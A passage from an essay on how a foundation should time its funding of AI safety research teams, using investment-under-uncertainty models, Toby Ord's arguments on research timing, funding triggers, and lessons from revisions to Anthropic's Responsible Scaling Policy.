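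A funder should be careful about counting on the saving from stopping early. Jeon and Nishihara cite a study of American commercial construction in which developers abandoned about a third of projects during planning, but completed more than 99% of those that reached construction. Finishing most of them was presumably sensible. Still, a foundation that has persuaded ten people to change careers may find it hard to stop, even when the evidence favors stopping. A funder that commits to a three-year grant also gives up much of the saving.

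Flexibility during construction can strengthen the case for waiting. Majd and Pindyck's *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* models projects in which a firm spends in stages, up to some maximum rate, and can adjust its spending as news arrives. In the model, this flexibility makes uncertainty discourage investment even more, because a firm that can hold back each payment has a reason to wait before every stage. Research grants are partly similar, although a team that loses its funding for six months may have broken up by the time the money returns.

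### Counting teams that are still in training

Bar-Ilan and colleagues proved another result that applies to funders. The company's decision about its next power station depends only on its committed capacity, which is the capacity already working plus the capacity still being built. The split between the two doesn't matter, because a station ordered today can't supply power for eight years, and by then every station now under construction will be running.

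Suppose the world needs five teams that can test groups of agents. Two are working, and other funders are building two more. A foundation that counts only working teams will build three at $20 million each, two more than needed. If it also counts the teams being built, it will build one. Counting teams that people have only discussed is the opposite mistake, because every funder may then leave the work to someone else.

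The count of researchers needs adjusting because they take different lengths of time to train and some leave. A foundation that needs people in month 30 shouldn't count an engineer who won't be ready to set research direction until 2031. If 10% of senior researchers leave each year, about eight of today's ten will remain in month 24. Bar-Ilan and colleagues observe that if a company can stop construction, its committed capacity is only the most it might have when a new station would open. Similarly, if a team's funders may change their minds, its planned size is only the most it might reach.

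### Where the comparison with power stations fails

Several of these models' assumptions fit safety research poorly, and they don't all favour the same decision. The electricity company knows what a shortage costs because it can buy power from its neighbours. A funder short of researchers may be able to rely on companies' staff for problems that companies want to solve, which lowers the cost of waiting. For other problems, there may be no researchers available at any price.

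Bar-Ilan and colleagues also assume in their model that power stations always work and last forever. But a research team may spend 24 months on methods that fail, or that suit agents nobody uses any more. This risk strengthens the case for waiting, and the chance of building the wrong team covers only part of that risk.

Safety research can change the need for safety research, whereas the company's demand for electricity doesn't depend on what it builds. An early team might persuade developers to give agents fewer permissions, which would postpone the date of need. It might instead make agents trustworthy enough for firms to use them sooner, which would bring the date forward.

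Finally, demand in the electricity model keeps changing at random, so uncertainty about it never ends. The foundation's rule assumes that one piece of evidence in month 12 resolves the uncertainty. The truth is probably in between. If the evidence is still ambiguous in month 12, the foundation will have lost a year and will face much the same decision again.

The foundation would benefit from knowing when the evidence will arrive. *News About News* (Drazen and Sakellaris, 1994) studies how firms' investment depends on what they know about the timing of future information. Suppose d is $1.2 million a month, and the evidence has a 70% chance of arriving in month 12 and a 30% chance of arriving in month 24. If the foundation must choose between committing now and waiting for the evidence, it should commit, because d exceeds $1.04 million. If it knew the evidence would arrive in month 12, it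 should wait instead, while month 24 would still favor committing. Learning which date is correct would be worth almost $1 million to the foundation, even if it learned nothing more about agents. A company could therefore help funders by announcing when it will publish data on how long its customers let agents work without approval, even before it publishes the data.

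## What to start early and what to leave until later

The decision rule treats the $20 million programme as a single purchase, but the foundation can buy some parts now and others later. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, discusses which kinds of work to do first. Existential risks are threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. Ord was considering work spread over decades, so only some of his advice applies to a foundation with 30 months.

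### Why Ord put training early and research late

Ord's reason for delay is that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take and how to reduce it. He imagines a researcher who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that AI was not the largest risk, that another part of AI mattered more, that mainstream researchers would have solved her problem anyway, or that she should have worked on regulation. Ord thought it quite plausible that doing specific research early had less than a tenth of the expected value of doing it later.

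Ord thought other kinds of work were worth more if people did them early. Changing course saves more effort the sooner it happens. Self-improvement, such as taking a degree or making an organization run better, brings benefits for longer the earlier it happens. Growth can compound, and Ord guessed that an early hour spent persuading people to join could produce a hundred hours of work later. Research also needs an early start when its steps must be done one after another.

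He was least certain about serial depth. Examples from business suggested to him that work that has to be done in sequence needs a head start of a couple of years at most, and he didn't know how to weigh that head start against the danger of working on the wrong problem. He recommended more course setting, self-improvement and growth over the next decade, and more research on specific risks in the decades after that.

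This advice relied on Ord's conclusion that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years away. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. Among the leading AI researchers in the survey, the median was 2050.

### What survives a shorter horizon

The argument from growth is weakest when the horizon is short. In the earlier model of supervision, the number of senior researchers grows by about 21% a year. At that rate, one extra supervisor today becomes about 300 in 30 years, but only 1.6 in 30 months. Ord's hundredfold return would take about 24 years.

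Serial depth matters much more when timelines are short. A two-year head start hardly affects a 30-year plan, but it takes up most of a 30-month one. Ord trusted this consideration least, but it is now probably the best reason to start early.

Nearsightedness still matters, but a 90% discount looks too large for work on agents. In 2014 researchers had to guess what dangerous AI systems would be like, whereas they can now test agents that customers use every day. The size of the discount greatly affects the foundation's decision. If early work had a 90% chance of suiting the wrong kind of agent, the foundation should commit the whole $20 million now only if a month without the team cost more than about $32 million, compared with $1.67 million if there were no such risk.

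Course setting is still worth doing when time is short, because a few people can do it in a month by reading incident reports and asking whether the money is going to the right problem. Self-improvement is worth doing only if the training ends before the foundation needs the skill. A security specialist who can run experiments within five months will be ready in time, unlike an engineer who needs four years to learn to set direction.

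Ord still thinks there may be plenty of time. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), he gave a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, which he loosely defined as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% range ran from 3 to 100 years. He put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a project that takes five years to produce results keeps about 80% of its value. He lists founding organizations, training students and changing careers among the slow projects that can be worth starting. He also argued that direct safety work gains value from being done now, while it is more neglected than it will be later, which weakens his 2014 case for postponing it.

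The foundation shouldn't simply adopt 2038 as its date of need, because agents can do serious harm long before they could take over the world. But Ord's range is a good reason to keep some projects that would miss month 30.

When the Global Priorities Project version of the 2014 essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter defended early direct research. The commenter argued that interesting research attracts people who want to do research, while talk about research attracts people who like to talk. The commenter also argued that working on a concrete problem teaches people what to study next, which they may not learn from any amount of abstract planning. Another reply questioned whether 25 to 35 years was a long time.

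Ord had anticipated some of this. He accepted that early research could show whether a risk was credible and could attract academics' attention, but he valued it for its effects on course setting and growth. The two views differ little for a funder, because both favour a small amount of specific research at the start. Another reason to support the commenter's view is that newcomers mostly learn research judgement by doing projects.

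### Sorting the spending

The foundation can sort its possible purchases by lead time and salvage share. It can estimate the salvage share by asking how much it would still have paid for each one if it had known a services world was coming. The salvage shares below are judgements, as are the lead times for incident reporting and for methods tied to one design.

| Purchase | Lead time | Salvage share | When to buy |
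|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who can supervise others | 18–72 months if they must retrain | 70–90% | Now |
| Incident reporting | 12–24 months | 70–90% | Now |
| Test environments | 10–16 months | 40–70% | Now |
| General engineering and security skill | 2–5 months to run experiments | 80–95% | Now, though less urgent |
| Research on interactions among different companies' agents | Five years or more | 30–60% | A little now |
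| Methods tied to one agent design | 2–6 months, given a team and a test environment | 0–20% | After the evidence |

Supervisors come first because the foundation can't train many other people without them. They would also be useful in a services world, where they could direct research on malicious users or harmful products. The supervisors' salvage share is below 100% because of the pivot penalty.

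Incident reporting requires agreements under which AI companies promptly tell an independent group about failures, and people who can interpret the records. Companies take time to trust an outside group with this information, and researchers in 2029 will have no records of failures in 2027 unless someone keeps them at the time. In a services world, the group could still investigate misuse and faulty products. Incident reporting can also provide evidence sooner. If clear evidence arrived in month 6 instead of month 12, the foundation could wait for it before building a team and still have the team by month 30, even with a 24-month lead time.

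Researchers can't test a method until they have a test environment, so building one late delays everything that follows. The foundation could wait until at least month 14 to start if it only needed the environment to exist by month 30, but researchers will need it sooner. The foundation should pay now for the parts likely to outlast today's agents, such as isolated machines, activity logs and scoring software, and budget for new attacks later.

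General engineering and security skill is the least urgent of the skills to fund early. A foundation that only wanted people to run experiments could start retraining software engineers in month 25. It should start sooner because some of them can learn to lead projects, which takes 9 to 24 months, and because it loses very little if it later needs them for other work. Companies can readily redirect such people. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. A foundation has no comparable staff to reassign, so it has to support some of these people in advance.

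The timing of research on interactions among different companies' agents is the hardest to decide. It takes a long time, and companies have little reason to do it for everyone else, but much of it could be wasted in a services world. The foundation could pay a few people to develop the concepts and build small tests, and wait for evidence before funding a large programme.

Work on methods tied to one agent design should wait. A detector trained on the attacks that currently work against one product, or interpretability tools trained for a single model, would lose most of their value when the design changes, even in an agentic world. An experienced team with a test environment can produce such methods fairly quickly, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that AI researchers can now do much of this work cheaply. Ord's advice to leave specific research until later therefore fits these methods.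 Starting such a project early can still be worthwhile if its main purpose is to train a newcomer.

### Committing a quarter of the money

Suppose the foundation spends $5 million of its $20 million now, on supervisors and test environments, and that this cuts the remaining lead time from 24 months to 12. If the evidence in month 12 points to an agentic world, the foundation spends the other $15 million and has its team in month 24, six months before it is needed instead of six months late.

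If the evidence points to a services world, the foundation has risked only $5 million. If the two worlds are equally likely and half the spending can be salvaged, the expected waste is 0.5 × 0.5 × $5 million, or $1.25 million, compared with $5 million if the foundation commits everything now.

| | Commit $20m now | Commit $5m now | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay if evidence arrives in month 12 | None | None | 6 months |
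| Delay if evidence arrives in month 24 | None | 6 months | 18 months |
| Expected waste | $5m | $1.25m | None |

If the evidence is certain to arrive in month 12, partial commitment is better than full commitment, since both have the team ready on time. Partial commitment is also better than waiting if a month without the team costs more than about $0.42 million. If there is a 30% chance that the evidence won't arrive until month 24, partial commitment is best when a month without the team costs between about $0.3 million and $4.2 million. Below that range waiting is best, and above it full commitment is best. These figures leave out the cost of keeping the first group employed for a second year. Including it would narrow the range.

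Partial commitment has a smaller advantage over full commitment if the foundation can stop the full programme partway. Stopping it in month 12 would reduce its expected waste to $2.5 million. Partial commitment would still waste less, and it would spare the foundation from having to dismiss people it had just recruited.

All this depends on whether $5 million can take a year off the lead time. The foundation would have to hire people who can already supervise, because retraining others would take too long. It might pay four senior researchers $450,000 each and six engineers $250,000 each for a year, which would leave $1.7 million for computing, recruitment and a host organization. If each senior researcher can supervise three juniors, the group could take in 12 newcomers in month 12. But if all four came from other safety groups, the foundation would mostly have moved the shortage to those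 groups.

The test environment also has to suit whichever agents the evidence turns out to be about. A simulated office for one email assistant would not help much if the main danger came from hundreds of agents coordinating. The supervisors must still be there in month 12 and have time for newcomers, who must become useful within the following year. Newcomers could plausibly do that if they only need to run experiments, but not if they need to set direction.

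There is some room for error, because the lead time only needs to fall to 18 months for the team to be ready exactly on time. Slow administration could also use up those six months of slack. If the foundation gets clear evidence in month 12 and then takes six months to approve a grant, it will have no time to spare.

### How to write a trigger

A trigger is an observation that sets off a decision, with both agreed in advance. It should specify an observable signal, a date, a person who decides and money already set aside. A plan to "expand the programme if agents become important" lacks all four.

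If month 0 is December 2026, the foundation could write: "By 1 April 2028, the research director will check whether at least three of ten named companies have published figures showing that they let agents act for more than a day without approving individual steps. If so, the director will release the reserved $15 million within two months."

The signal is much more likely in an agentic world than in a services world, which is not true of a general increase in the number of firms using agents. Two people reading the same figures should also usually agree on whether the signal has occurred.

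With 12 months of lead time left, the foundation must start by month 18 to have the team in month 30. Contracts and payments take two months, so it must decide by month 16, which is April 2028. If evidence takes about four months to become public and understandable, the foundation will base its decision on what happened up to about month 12.

The foundation also has to decide what to do if the signal is ambiguous or the companies publish nothing. Suppose that in month 18 it can release the $15 million or wait six months for better evidence. In an agentic world, waiting costs $10 million if each month without the team costs $1.67 million. In a services world, releasing the money wastes $7.5 million. The foundation should therefore release the money if it thinks an agentic world is at least 43% likely. If each month without the team costs only $0.5 million, waiting costs $3 million and the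 required probability rises to 71%. A foundation that still considers the two worlds equally likely should release the money by default in the first case and hold it in the second.

One named person should make the decision and have a named deputy. If a committee must reach consensus, one doubtful member can delay the decision whenever a result is unclear. The money should already be in an account reserved for the programme, under a signed grant agreement, so that the team can make job offers as soon as the director decides.

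### When signals arrive late or thresholds move

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is probably the best-known attempt to govern AI development with triggers. When Anthropic adopted the policy in September 2023, it committed to apply stricter safeguards if a model crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. It would pause development and deployment if those safeguards were not ready.

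In February 2026, Anthropic replaced much of this policy and explained why, reporting successes as well as failures (Anthropic, 2026). The policy had pushed the company to develop better filters against weapons-related requests, and in May 2025 the company activated the stricter safeguards called ASL-3. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of the original announcement.

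But the signals had been much less clear than Anthropic expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. The company applied the safeguards anyway. This worked as a cautious default, but the unclear evidence gave Anthropic only a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

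Thresholds and required safeguards can also change as a company approaches them. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, according to the policy's change log. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state from the threats it covered, and the amendment excluded sophisticated insiders more generally. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it activated ASL-3 the same month.

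On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, its new policy dropped that threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) explains that the old threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, which had previously defined a higher level.

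These changes could be innocent. People understand a threshold better once a system is close to it, and Anthropic voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. But an outsider can't easily tell whether a new definition is better or just more convenient for the company. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic itself saw a perverse incentive in the old policy, because declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced the company to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause.

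The foundation can reduce this problem by freezing the wording of its trigger for a fixed period. If the director thinks the wording has become wrong, she could record two decisions, one under the old wording and one under the new. Reviewers could then see whether the change affected the result.

### When someone withdraws the promise

Anthropic's largest change in February was to drop its general commitment to pause. The later *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits Anthropic to delaying a highly capable model as needed to make it safe, but only while Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Anthropic can still choose to pause in other circumstances.

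Anthropic's main reason for dropping its flagship safety pledge was that the overall risk depends on every leading developer. It argued that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

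Anthropic also said that governments had acted slowly and that it might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. It cited a study by the research organization RAND that found security against the most capable attackers was "currently not possible". In 2023, Anthropic had left the safeguards for its policy's higher levels largely undefined, hoping to work them out as the models improved. A model could therefore reach one of those levels before the company had a response ready.

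Williams and Freund reacted rather negatively to the revision at first but became more positive after studying it. They valued the new public risk reports and thought it better to admit real constraints than to keep a promise the company wouldn't follow. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and an escape clause had made the old commitments conditional on what competitors did. They also worried that other companies might use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

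A foundation is in an easier position because releasing $15 million for research doesn't let a competitor overtake it. Late or unclear evidence, or a change of leadership, can still undermine its trigger for releasing the money. Anthropic's chief executive and board approved a revision to a promise that bound their own company. A signed grant agreement would give the team some protection if the foundation similarly changed its mind.

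A trigger is also more likely to survive if the action it requires is manageable. Anthropic now publishes goals that it considers ambitious but achievable. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reports that in February it set a goal of finding ways around its safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme by 1 January 2027. It met the goal on 6 October. This is only modest evidence because the company graded its own work, but a dated task within its power proved easier to carry out than a promise to stop.

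Companies may also act cautiously without any trigger. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out Amodei's principles for AI legislation and Anthropic's voluntary steps towards them. Mathur reports that the company had postponed the initial training of its next leading model by at least six weeks, until January, without an incident prompting it. The decision is evidence against the idea that Anthropic gave up on delay when it gave up the promise. But the foundation couldn't have planned around a delay it didn't know was coming, and six weeks is short compared with the time it takes to build a team.

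### When the team keeps its old topic

A foundation that starts early can make the opposite mistake and stick with a topic after the case for it weakens. Suppose its first $5 million pays for a group that studies how large numbers of agents coordinate, and the evidence in month 12 shows that firms mostly use bounded services. The people best placed to interpret this evidence have spent a year becoming experts in agent coordination. They may sincerely believe that the dangerous agents will appear next year, and the pivot penalty gives them another reason to stay with the topic.

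If the group continues for two more years at $5 million a year and none of the work proves useful, the foundation wastes $15 million in a services world. At equal odds, the expected waste is $7.5 million, compared with $5 million if the foundation commits the full $20 million now and redirects the team when the evidence comes. The salvage share therefore depends on whether people change what they do and on how useful their skills would be elsewhere.

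Moving money out of a line of research can be slow even when the organization doing the research doubts it. MIRI, for example, took more than three years to part with its Agent Foundations team. Some of those researchers may have been right to persist, but a funder who expected to redirect the money within a few months would have been badly wrong.

When the foundation makes the first grant, it can write down the conditions for changing topic. It might list signs that agents are remaining marginal, set a review for month 12 and ask someone outside the team to decide. It should also set aside perhaps six months' pay for retraining, so that researchers don't lose their jobs for admitting that the evidence no longer favors their topic.

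This trigger should require evidence about as strong as the trigger for expanding the programme does, because a year with few reported incidents would not show that agents are marginal. A team that changed topic after every such year would also never finish research whose steps take several years.
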